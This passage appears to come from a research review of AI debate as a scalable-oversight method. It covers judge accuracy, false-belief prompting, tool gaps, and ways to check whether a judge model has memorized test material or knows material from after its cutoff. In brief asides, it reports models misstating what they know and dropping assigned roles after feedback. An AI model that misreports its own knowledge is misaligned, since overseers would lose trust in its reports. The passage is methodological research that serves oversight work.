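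Mathematics problems with a single final answer may make this harder. A solution can contain a real error and end with the right number, so a judge who accepts the critic's objection still has to work out the answer. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues concluded after pilot debates that such problems were a poor test.

### Does debate help people but not models?

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and chose AI judges that ranked below it on general benchmarks. The commercial models among these judges could still answer most of the questions correctly before the debates, and the researchers acknowledge that this left little room for improvement.

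Carro and colleagues report how many judges switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Readers can use these figures to calculate how often a debate corrected a judge who started out wrong, and how often it misled one who started out right.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
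| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% (13 of 30) | 1% (2 of 168) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% (8 of 27) | 6% (11 of 171) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% (6 of 14) | 0% (0 of 184) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% (10 of 16) | 6% (11 of 180) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% (5 of 28) | 10% (17 of 162) |

Together, the five commercial models corrected 37% of their wrong answers and lost 5% of their right ones. People corrected 35% and lost 11%. By this measure, the models used the debates at least as well as people did. The models' overall accuracy barely changed because they started with few wrong answers to correct and many right answers to lose. Much of the contrast between people and commercial models therefore seems to come from the models' higher initial accuracy.

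The calculation is rough. Each model judged most debates twice, with the arguments in both orders, so its errors cover fewer separate questions than their number implies. The questions that a well-read model gets wrong may also be unusually hard or badly worded, especially since no outside expert checked them. Finally, the models differ, and Claude Sonnet 4 clearly did worse than the rest.

Three small open models had more room to improve but got worse, so the head start does not explain their results. Accuracy fell from 74% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 68% to 59% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3 4B, although only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. The models favoured whichever argument came first. Llama chose correctly 83% of the time when the right side spoke first and 42% when it spoke second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias when Carro and colleagues tested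 it with assigned beliefs.

The AI judges in this study mostly either knew the subject already or were too weak to weigh the arguments. None matched the human participants, who were competent readers but did not know the subject. A fair comparison between people and models would need an AI judge that did.

### Telling a judge to believe something false

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the head start by giving the models beliefs. In the instructions, they gave half of the judges a true general claim about the topic and the other half a false one, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They told the judges to answer from that perspective.

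The resulting starting accuracy of about 50% combines models that almost always answered correctly with models that almost always answered incorrectly, so it doesn't mean the judges were guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97% of the time when given the true claim. When given the false one, it was right 3.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 94 out of 100. People who held the false belief were right 20% of the time, with an average confidence of 61. The model could reach its scores just by choosing the answer that fitted its instructions.

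Its verdict after a debate is just as hard to interpret. The prompt included the instruction "Do not rely on general knowledge" but allowed judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. One debate was about whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s, and a debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. A judge who has never heard of Concorde has to decide whether to trust this. A model playing such a judge recognizes the claim as true and has to predict whether its character would be convinced. A right answer may mean that the debate persuaded the character or that the model stopped playing the part, and a wrong answer may only mean that the model was following instructions.

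When judges were assigned false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 had corrected 13 of its 30 mistakes. Carro and colleagues accept that part of this pattern may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions rather than real changes in belief.

Research on simulated students also suggests that models prompted to be ignorant only act ignorant. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils answered 69% of questions correctly, while six models told to act like fifth-graders scored between 96% and 99%. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models told to hold a misconception could produce reasoning that fitted it. But after any feedback, even feedback that didn't address the misconception, they tended to drop it and solve the problem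 afresh. Real students should respond more to feedback that explains their mistake.

Some models are better than others at playing a character who knows less than they do. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could avoid using information their character had not heard or could not understand. Open-weight models used such information in most replies, while most proprietary models left it out. But even a model that plays the role well needs the facts to know what to leave out, so it can't stand in for a judge who lacks them.

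Carro and colleagues also tried to change the beliefs of the small open models by altering their internal activity directly. On its own, this barely instilled the false beliefs in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, it lowered accuracy even among judges meant to keep the true belief.

### Giving only the debaters a tool

Giving debaters a tool that the judge lacks can create a real gap. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some debaters but not to the judge, GPT-4o mini. The task was 100 school mathematics problems from the public dataset GSM8K, each with the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

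They objected to judge accuracy as a measure of oversight. If a judge believes everything an AI tells it, and the AI happens to be honest, the judge will be very accurate without overseeing anything. They proposed to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}},$$

where *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the right answer when the AI argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer when the AI argues for that instead. If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge that always believes the AI produces a difference of zero.

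For the reported results, they replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. For a judge alone, or one watching a debate with simultaneous speeches, the score equals 4*p* − 2, where *p* is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer. So on average the judge assigned the right answer about 81% alone and about 85% after a debate. The judge was already good at these problems, which left only a small knowledge gap for debate to close.

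The experiment also provides little evidence about the calculator's effect, because the debaters were stronger models than the judge anyway and the reported averages include debaters without the tool. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had asked for wrong answers based on misunderstandings of the problem, because debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make arithmetic mistakes. A calculator is little help in deciding whether "four more than last time" means adding or subtracting.

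A better test would use the same model as debater and judge, and ask questions whose answers depend on what the tool can find out. For example, only the debaters might be able to run a program whose output is in dispute. The experimenter could later let the judge run it too, which would provide the informed judge that most skill-gap experiments lack. However, this gap resembles the one created by hiding a text, because the judge lacks the tool's output rather than the ability to reason about it.

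### How large the gap should be

Skill-gap results should carry over best to work where faults are hard to find but easy to confirm. Suppose last year's model reviews a payment program written by this year's model. The older model might not test a refund larger than the original payment, but once a critic suggests that case, it can trace what the program does. The successful debates about code and logic worked this way.

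They are weaker evidence about disputes over facts, such as the one about the catalyst, where the judge has no calculation to repeat. In both the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and the 2026 training study, each strong model also came from the same developer as its judge. Such models probably share much of their knowledge and some of their mistakes, and a critic can't point out an error it shares with the judge.

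The gap between judge and debaters can also be too wide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants either debated or worked through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative method, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. This fits the idea that weak judges struggle to follow an adversarial exchange, but the pattern appeared with only one pair of consultants. With a second pair, the difference between the methods did not vary significantly across judges.

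Experimenters therefore need a judge that can follow the debate but can't already do the task as well as the debaters, and they can't find one from general rankings. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was the strong debater for Carro and colleagues and the weak judge for Elasky and colleagues in the same year. Experimenters have to test the judge and the critic on the actual questions, and test them again whenever either model changes.

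## Testing whether the judge already knows the material

A blind judge that scores well above 50% on two-choice questions may remember some of the answers, or it may be good at guessing. Suppose it remembers a share *m* of the answers and guesses the rest with accuracy *g*. Its blind accuracy is then

$$b = m + (1-m)\,g.$$

The experimenter measures *b* but knows neither *m* nor *g*. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the trained judges' final accuracy was 67.0% blind and 77.7% with a debate. If the judge guesses at random whenever it doesn't remember the answer, *g* is 50% and *m* is 34%. Its accuracy with a debate on the questions it doesn't remember then depends on how many of its remembered answers it keeps. If it keeps them all, that accuracy is (77.7 − 34) / 66, or about 66%. If it switches to the wrong answer on a tenth of them, that accuracy is about 71%. But the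 wording of the questions may let the judge guess with 67% accuracy, in which case *m* is zero.

| Assumed guessing accuracy | Share of answers remembered | Debate accuracy on the rest, if the judge keeps all remembered answers | Debate accuracy on the rest, if it loses a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 66% | 71% |
| 60% | 17.5% | 73% | 75% |
| 67% | 0% | 78% | 78% |

Every row fits the same two published scores, so blind accuracy alone cannot separate memory from guessing.

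The share of the gap recovered is less sensitive to this problem. Let *d* be the judge's accuracy with a debate, and *i* its accuracy with the full text, both on the questions it doesn't remember. If it gets the remembered questions right in every condition, then

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{(1-m)(d-g)}{(1-m)(i-g)} = \frac{d-g}{i-g}.$$

The judge's memory cancels out, so the earlier estimate of about 40% for the Anthropic experiment holds whether *m* is 34% or zero. This fails if the debate leads the judge to abandon a right answer it remembered or reminds it of one it had forgotten.

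### Could leakage have hidden a benefit of debate?

The same calculation applies to a public exchange about the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which found that debate did little for judges when nothing was hidden from them. A reader suggested that the judges might have seen the test questions in training, which would make debate and consultancy produce similar results. One of the Google DeepMind authors doubted that the team had checked for this in any depth, but argued that it could not be the main cause because no method had come close to 100% accuracy, so the judges could not have memorized every question.

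That argument shows only that *m* is below 100%. If the judge keeps its remembered answers, a benefit on the other questions is multiplied by 1 − *m* in the overall score. Since guessing should be right at least half the time, *m* can be at most 2*b* − 1. A judge with a blind score of 75% therefore remembers at most half of the answers, so leakage can reduce the measured benefit by at most half. At 90%, the judge may remember 80% of the answers, and a 15-point benefit would shrink to three points, too little to detect with the 128 questions the study used per task. The argument is therefore reasonable for a judge with a blind score of 75% but weak for one at 90%.

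Leakage can also produce a null result when the judge's accuracy is moderate. Suppose the judge remembers the answers to half of the questions and gets half of the rest right, for a score of 75%. After debates, it abandons a tenth of the answers it remembered, which lowers its score by five points, but its accuracy on the other questions rises from 50% to 60%, which raises its score by five. It still scores 75%. Two of the four judges in the study did worse after debates on these tasks. They could have abandoned answers they remembered, or they could simply have been bad at judging debates.

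The author also expected leakage to affect all the compared methods, hopefully to a similar extent. Consultancy may be an exception, because a judge that remembers the answer can dismiss a consultant who argues for the wrong one. This raises consultancy's score and narrows debate's lead.

### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to search the judge's training data for the test material. This requires a judge whose training data is public, such as OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. To find texts that OLMo 2 had not seen, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) kept a candidate text only if fewer than 20% of its sequences of 13 consecutive tokens appeared anywhere in the training data. An earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80%.

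For a QuALITY judge, the search would have to cover the stories, the questions and their answers, and anything that retells the plots. A plot summary can reveal why Orla burned the logbook without sharing any long phrase with the story. The text that Yang and colleagues generated about the QuALITY stories can also reveal answers this way.

When the developer keeps the training data secret, researchers can only search for the material elsewhere. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M, 2026) searched for matching words and flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated, with a peak of 66.7% in philosophy. But the 513 questions cover 57 subjects, an average of nine each, so the peak probably represents six questions.

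Finding no match in such a search is also weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a text, because the model may have seen it in a source that wasn't searched. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, took passages that commercial models had recited from published books and looked for them in two open web collections totalling about eight trillion tokens. They found no exact match for 61% of the passages, or for about 90% of those longer than 150 words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation produced many more matches, but about 13% of the longest passages were still missing. Yet 80 of the 81 books are in pirated collections that developers may have used.

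### Tests based on probabilities

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, and the probabilities tend to be slightly higher for text from its training data than for similar new text. Membership inference uses such differences to decide whether a particular text was in the training data. One well-known test, Min-K%, looks only at the least likely tokens:

$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i \in E}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

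where *E* is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A new text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely. If the model has trained on the text, even these should have become more likely.

Tests of whether a model was trained on a text have often been benchmarked on Wikipedia, with text from before 2017 as the training examples and text from after 2023 as the unseen examples. The two groups therefore differed in date as well as in whether the model had trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports a check that replaced the training examples with older Wikipedia text that the developers had held out of training. Min-K% and similar tests still separated this text from the newer pages, so they had been detecting a text's date rather than whether the model had trained on it. According to *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks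 for Foundation Models* (2024), a classifier can separate the two groups without any access to the model, by working out whether a text comes from before or after 2023. *SoK* (2024) documents strong differences of this kind between training and unseen examples in six test collections, including collections of books.

An experimenter using QuALITY could easily repeat this mistake. If they compare its 1950s science fiction with stories from last year, a test may indicate that the judge has read the older stories merely because their language is old.

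The tests are much weaker when the training texts and the new texts are closely matched. Researchers usually score the tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. The best of 18 tests reached an AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% reached 0.57 on text from the first stage of training. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried a method that trains many comparison models and so needs much more compute, but its AUC also stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024)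 offers two explanations. Models see most of their large training datasets only once, which may leave little trace, and new texts share many phrases with old ones.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace that training documents leave in a model by repeating a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They then compared their model with the Allen Institute's original, which was trained on otherwise identical data. Even with this ideal comparison, their main test caught only 3.8% of new documents inserted once, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The test caught most of the research papers they inserted repeatedly once the number of copies reached between four and eight.

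Training on a whole collection is easier to detect than training on a single document. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. They needed 87 pairs when they used a less similar comparison model, the public checkpoint from before the repeated stage. QuALITY has enough stories for this, but the experimenter would also need a similar number of comparable stories that the judge had never seen, as well as an earlier version of the judge and its token probabilities, which commercial developers often don't provide.

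In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods of detecting whether a model has trained on a given dataset. Across 25 models, the methods gave the right result in 201 of 335 cases. The first method compares the suspect dataset with one that the model has definitely not seen. It worked on closely matched data but wrongly flagged two benchmarks that OLMo 2 had not trained on, possibly because their training and test questions differ in style or difficulty. The second method generates imitation texts to use as the unseen dataset. With 2,000 documents per dataset, the imitations were too easy to tell from real text, and only 12 of 32 results were right, compared with 23 of 32 when the generator had far more data. The third method checks whether showing the model one example from a dataset makes it less confident about another, which may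 be a sign of memorization. It gave nearly the same scores to material the model had trained on and to similar material it had not.

Even a perfect membership test would show only whether the judge had trained on a story, not whether it could still answer questions about it.

### Asking for names, endings and exact words

Researchers can test for memory more directly by asking the model for details. *Speak, Memory* (2023) introduced the masked-name test, which gives the model a passage of 40 to 60 tokens with one name removed and no other names in it. For the lighthouse story, the passage might describe someone laying a logbook on the fire. A model that reliably fills in "Orla" was probably trained on the story, since nothing in the passage points to her name. The test needs no token probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

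However, some names are easy to guess. *What has ChatGPT read?* (2023) reports running the test on archaeological texts, where ChatGPT consistently got eleven names right. One was "Marcus" in the phrase "Flannery and Marcus", which can be guessed just from knowing that these two archaeologists often publish together. The original test excludes passages containing other names for this reason. *OWL* (2025) adds a check that shuffles the words of the passage to see how much a right answer depends on their order.

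For experiments with role-playing models, *ANIMASK* (2026) describes five tests run on every story. The model had to identify the work from its first 300 words, fill in a masked name, continue a passage, predict the ending, and say what it knew of the work from its title. The researchers checked every warning by hand and found no real case of memory, only common names, headings that recur in every scene, and technical faults. They replaced one story because any model could guess the names in it. Predicting the ending is the test closest to what matters in a debate, because a judge can forget a character's name and still remember what the character did and why.

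In a continuation test, the model gets some text and has to reproduce exactly what comes next. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models. It calculated the probability that a model would continue 50 tokens of a book with exactly the next 50, and counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few famous ones almost completely. Across the whole collection that the books came from, it had memorized only about 0.6% of passages.

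The judge may therefore have memorized a few stories even if the average is low, so experimenters should report results for each story separately. The stories in QuALITY are probably less likely than most to be memorized, because they are magazine fiction from the 1950s that few people read, and Liu and colleagues found that models memorized more of the books with more reader ratings (a correlation of 0.70).

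Positive results from this test are trustworthy. When Cooper and colleagues ran it on books published after the models were trained, it detected only copyright notices and popular quotations. A negative result is less informative, because a judge can know a story's plot without being able to recite any of its text.

### Comparing original questions with reworded or new ones

An experimenter can test whether a judge has memorized questions by rewording them or replacing them with new ones and checking whether its accuracy drops. Rewording can miss memorization, though, because memorized knowledge often survives it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming and database tasks, each with four possible values to insert. The correct value depended on an arbitrary association that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained one copy of each model on the associations for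 half of the tasks and a second copy on those for the other half, so for each task, one copy had seen the answer and the other had not.

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The advantage was almost the same with paraphrased tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the structure of the data or the program. An experimenter who compared only original and paraphrased questions would have found hardly any difference and might have concluded that the models were uncontaminated. We can infer little about ordinary training from the size of the effect, because Singh repeated each training record 32 times.

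New questions avoid this problem if they concern new material. It would help to test a QuALITY judge on three sets of questions: the public ones, new ones about the same stories, and new ones about stories the judge cannot have read. A drop in accuracy from the first set to the second suggests that the judge has memorized the public questions, and a drop from the second to the third suggests that it knows the stories. This works only if the sets are equally difficult. The new questions would need to be screened with hurried and unhurried readers, as Pang and colleagues did, and answers about the new stories would have to be as hard to guess without reading as answers about the old ones.

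### A clean test may not survive training the judge

Researchers often train a judge before using it, and this training can make the judge recall memorized text that earlier tests missed. Liu and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for passages from 81 books, and it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on other published books, as a company might do to build a writing assistant. The fine-tuned models produced long passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, some of them over 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that fine-tuning on published books had restored the models' ability to recall text memorized during their original training.

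Tests on Llama 3.1 405B support this explanation. Its developer has released versions from before and after the training that turns the model into a chat assistant. The earlier version recited a great deal, while the chat version recited almost nothing. Fine-tuning the chat version on published books restored much of its ability to recite. A chat model's failure to recite a text may therefore show only that its developer has trained it not to.

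The judge in the Anthropic experiment and the one that Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned both learned from debates full of genuine quotations from published stories. Learning to judge is a different task from learning to write prose, so it may improve recall much less or not at all. Still, part of the Anthropic judge's improvement during training could have come from better recall of the stories. The trained blind judge does not rule this out, because its training examples contained no quotations. A better control would give the trained debate judge the questions alone. Experimenters should also repeat any memory tests after training the judge.

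### When quotations bring back a memory

Quotations may also help a judge recall the material during the debate, without any training. This is an inference from research on recall rather than a finding from a debate experiment. Cooper and colleagues found that models could continue more passages from a book when they first saw a longer stretch of the book.

Models often fail to recall facts that they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When given the text that precedes each fact in its article, the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models completed 95% to 98% of the facts. When asked about the same facts without that text and without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Some of the difference arises because the second test was stricter, requiring a model to answer four versions of each question, two of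 them reversed. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

Even a small cue can help a model answer correctly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them complete the rest. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token, whereas a random first token made them less accurate. The first token also narrows down the possible answers, so not every correction is a recovered memory.

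The effect may be smaller in debates because the blind judge already sees both answers, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones, but not when they could choose from a list. Facts in Wikipedia also tend to appear many times in training data, while an obscure story may appear once or twice.

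But a small effect could still matter. In the first row of the table above, the judge remembers 34% of the answers and gets about 66% of the others right after a debate, 16 points better than guessing. If quotations reminded it of the answers to a fifth of those other questions, its accuracy on the rest would be only about 58%, and roughly half of the apparent benefit of debate would come from memory.

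A suitable control is a judge that sees the question, the two answers, the story's title and author, and every quotation from the debate, but none of the arguments. It is as likely as the debate judge to recognize the story, so any gain from the full debate must come from the arguments. There may be no such gain on QuALITY, since Khan and colleagues' AI judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. The control judge should also have the same chance to reason before answering as the debate judge. Radhakrishnan had planned a blind baseline with step-by-step reasoning for the Anthropic experiment, and the results of Calderon and colleagues are a good reason to include one.

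This control still cannot show whether a quotation helped by providing evidence or by reminding the judge of the story. To find out, an experimenter could give another judge passages of the same length from the same story that are irrelevant to the question. For the question about Orla, these might describe the harbour or the weather. If these passages raise accuracy above the blind score, the judge is probably remembering the story.

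### Contaminating a model on purpose

In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) deliberately contaminated Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 50% to 82%. They then used it in debates where one model defended the official answer and the other proposed and defended an alternative. The judge did not see which answer was official. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides.

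As a debater, the contaminated model was no better than before. It won 46% of its debates against the original model. Against DeepSeek V3, it won 16%, compared with 17% for the original. Cao and Zhao conclude that debate exposes shallow memorization. But memorizing the answers could help only a little in this format, because the side defending the official answer was given it anyway. The changes are also small. The largest drop against DeepSeek V3, from 12% to 6% when attacking the official answer, was a difference of three debates out of 50.

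Their other test is more relevant to contaminated judges. Seven models judged the same tournament between four debaters. The contaminated model ranked the debaters in the same order as five of the other six, including its original version.

| Debates won, by judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 |
| Contaminated Llama 3.1 8B | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 |
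| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 |

This ranking does not measure the judge's accuracy. Each debater defended the official answer in 150 of the 600 debates, so a judge that always picked that answer from memory would give every debater 150 wins. Mistral 7B came close to this result because it repeatedly failed to give its verdicts in the required format, and the software awarded those debates to the official answer by default. If the contaminated judge had relied heavily on memory, its totals should also have moved towards 150. Instead, they spread out slightly more than before.

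This is mild evidence that the arguments still influenced the contaminated judge, but 50 questions are too few to settle the matter, and Cao and Zhao did not report how often each judge chose the right answer. For a stronger experiment, a researcher could borrow Singh's design and train one copy of the judge on half the questions and a second copy on the other half, then compare both copies' accuracy before and after debates. This would directly measure how much debate appears to help when the judge knows the answer and when it does not.

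### What removing suspect questions does to the result

Removing every question that the judge answers correctly when blind, the obvious response to contamination, also removes lucky guesses. If the Anthropic judge remembered 34% of its 500 answers, it knew 170 and guessed another 165 correctly, so removing all 335 would discard half of the questions it did not remember. If it remembered none, all 335 of the removed questions would have been usable.

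The remaining questions would also make debate look better than it is. The judge got all of them wrong, so its baseline accuracy on them is zero. If its guesses vary between attempts, it would get some of them right on a second attempt without any help, and the experimenter would credit the debate for the improvement. Experimenters can avoid this by using one set of blind attempts to choose the questions and a separate set to measure the baseline.

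Removing questions also changes what kind are left. Well-known works are more likely to be memorized, so the remaining questions tend to be about obscure ones. These questions may also be unusually hard, badly worded, or marked with the wrong answer in the key. Filtering can remove some types of material more than others. Shi and colleagues found that their tests detected curated mathematics problems much more easily than other text, so a filter based on such tests would remove mathematics first.

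How much the obscurity of the material matters depends on the kind of expertise gap. If the debaters have a text hidden from the judge, its obscurity matters little because they can read it. If they rely on what they learned in training, a fact too obscure for the judge may be too obscure for them as well. In that case, filtering out questions the judge can answer also removes much of the debaters' advantage, and a poor result for debate might only mean that neither the judge nor the debaters knew the answer.

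Experimenters can reduce contamination by removing whole stories or topics instead of single questions, since a judge that remembers one answer from a story may remember others. They should also report results for both the full and filtered sets, and describe what they removed. If debate helps by a similar amount in both sets, contamination is less likely to explain the result. If it helps only in the filtered set, the judge's memory may have hidden a real benefit in the full set, but the benefit may also apply only to the harder, more obscure questions that remain after filtering.

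## Material published after the judge was trained

An experimenter can pick a text or event from after the judge's training ended and show it only to the debaters. As with QuALITY, this creates an information gap, but the experimenter does not have to rely on memory tests to show that the gap is real, because the material did not exist when the judge was trained. The QuALITY debates with AI judges used texts years older than the judges, so most of the evidence about this method comes from research on reading comprehension, coding, finance and forecasting.

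If a magazine publishes the lighthouse story in November 2026 and the judge is a model released that September, the judge can't recall why Orla burned the logbook, even when it sees the title or a quoted sentence. The debaters can be copies of the judge because they get the story in their prompts.

### Why the stated cutoff misleads

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Most developers publish one, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that they do so to warn users when answers become unreliable. Researchers who need to separate training material from test material can't treat it as a guarantee. The date may cover only the first and largest stage of training, while later stages use newer material, such as people's ratings of answers.

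Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5: February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. An experimenter needs the later one. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press had reported in October that a meeting was planned.

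A model's knowledge can also be older than the stated date suggests. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's "effective cutoff", the month whose versions the model assigned the highest probability. RedPajama, an open model, had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that data were versions from before 2023, because recent web crawls contain many old copies and the filters for duplicates had missed them. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeats the measurement on five more models.

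This kind of effective cutoff is unsuitable for choosing stories because it gives the date of the version a model knows best, while the experimenter needs the latest date the model knows anything about. RedPajama had trained on pages from 2023 despite its earlier effective cutoff.

### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.25 for events until February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Its stated cutoff was January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the middle period reflects later training on less data. Another likely cause is that people keep writing about an event for years, so there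 is less text about recent events when training ends. A judge may know some stories from such a period but not others.

Refusals complicate these measurements. A chat model may decline to answer questions about events after its stated cutoff even if it trained on reports of them. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem because the model has to pick an answer.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It defines a model's boundary as the first month in which accuracy has dropped to its later, lower level.

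| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

An experimenter who trusted the stated cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol would have treated material from March 2026 as new to the model, but its training data probably included some facts from that spring. The estimated cutoff is uncertain and mostly fell between March and June when Li and colleagues resampled the questions.

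The boundary also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic and policy news, two months after the stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of news ended in September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on US financial facts and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. A model may still know individual facts from after its boundary. These measurements can therefore show that a stated cutoff is too early, but not that a particular story is new to the judge.

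The model's release date is a safer limit, as Paleka and colleagues note, because most developers don't change a version's weights after releasing it. They also suggest adding a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff, but cutoffs now come so close to release that the buffer often ends near the release date anyway. Using the release date works only if the experimenter knows which version is running. Qian and colleagues dropped one model because they couldn't verify its version.

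A hosted model can also get recent facts from a web search or from hidden instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, though the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Experimenters should use a fixed version of the model, turn off search and write the whole prompt themselves. These conditions are easier to check when the model has open weights.

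Telling the judge to answer as of an earlier date is not a substitute for using material published after its training. When Qian and colleagues did this with GPT-5, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Experimenters also cannot rely on the judge to report what it knows. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 75% of the facts from its training period that it said it didn't know, compared with 33% for later facts. In an example from *ExAnte* (2025), a model had to write as of the end of 2011 and then remove any later information, but its corrected text said that Facebook's 2012 stock market listing had raised $16 billion.

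### Newly published novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a test whose format already suits debate. It consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. One claim in each pair is true, and the other gives a false account of the same event or character. For the lighthouse story, one claim might be that Orla burns the logbook after finding her brother's name on the duty roster, and the other that she burns it before finding his name. Each debater could defend one claim while the judge sees neither the roster nor the rest of the story.

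The claims came from 23 people who had already read the books, so nobody had to pay for reading time. Most earned $3 to $5 per pair, and the dataset cost $3,330, including checks by other readers. Running the commercial models cost about $8,000 because the books average 127,000 tokens.

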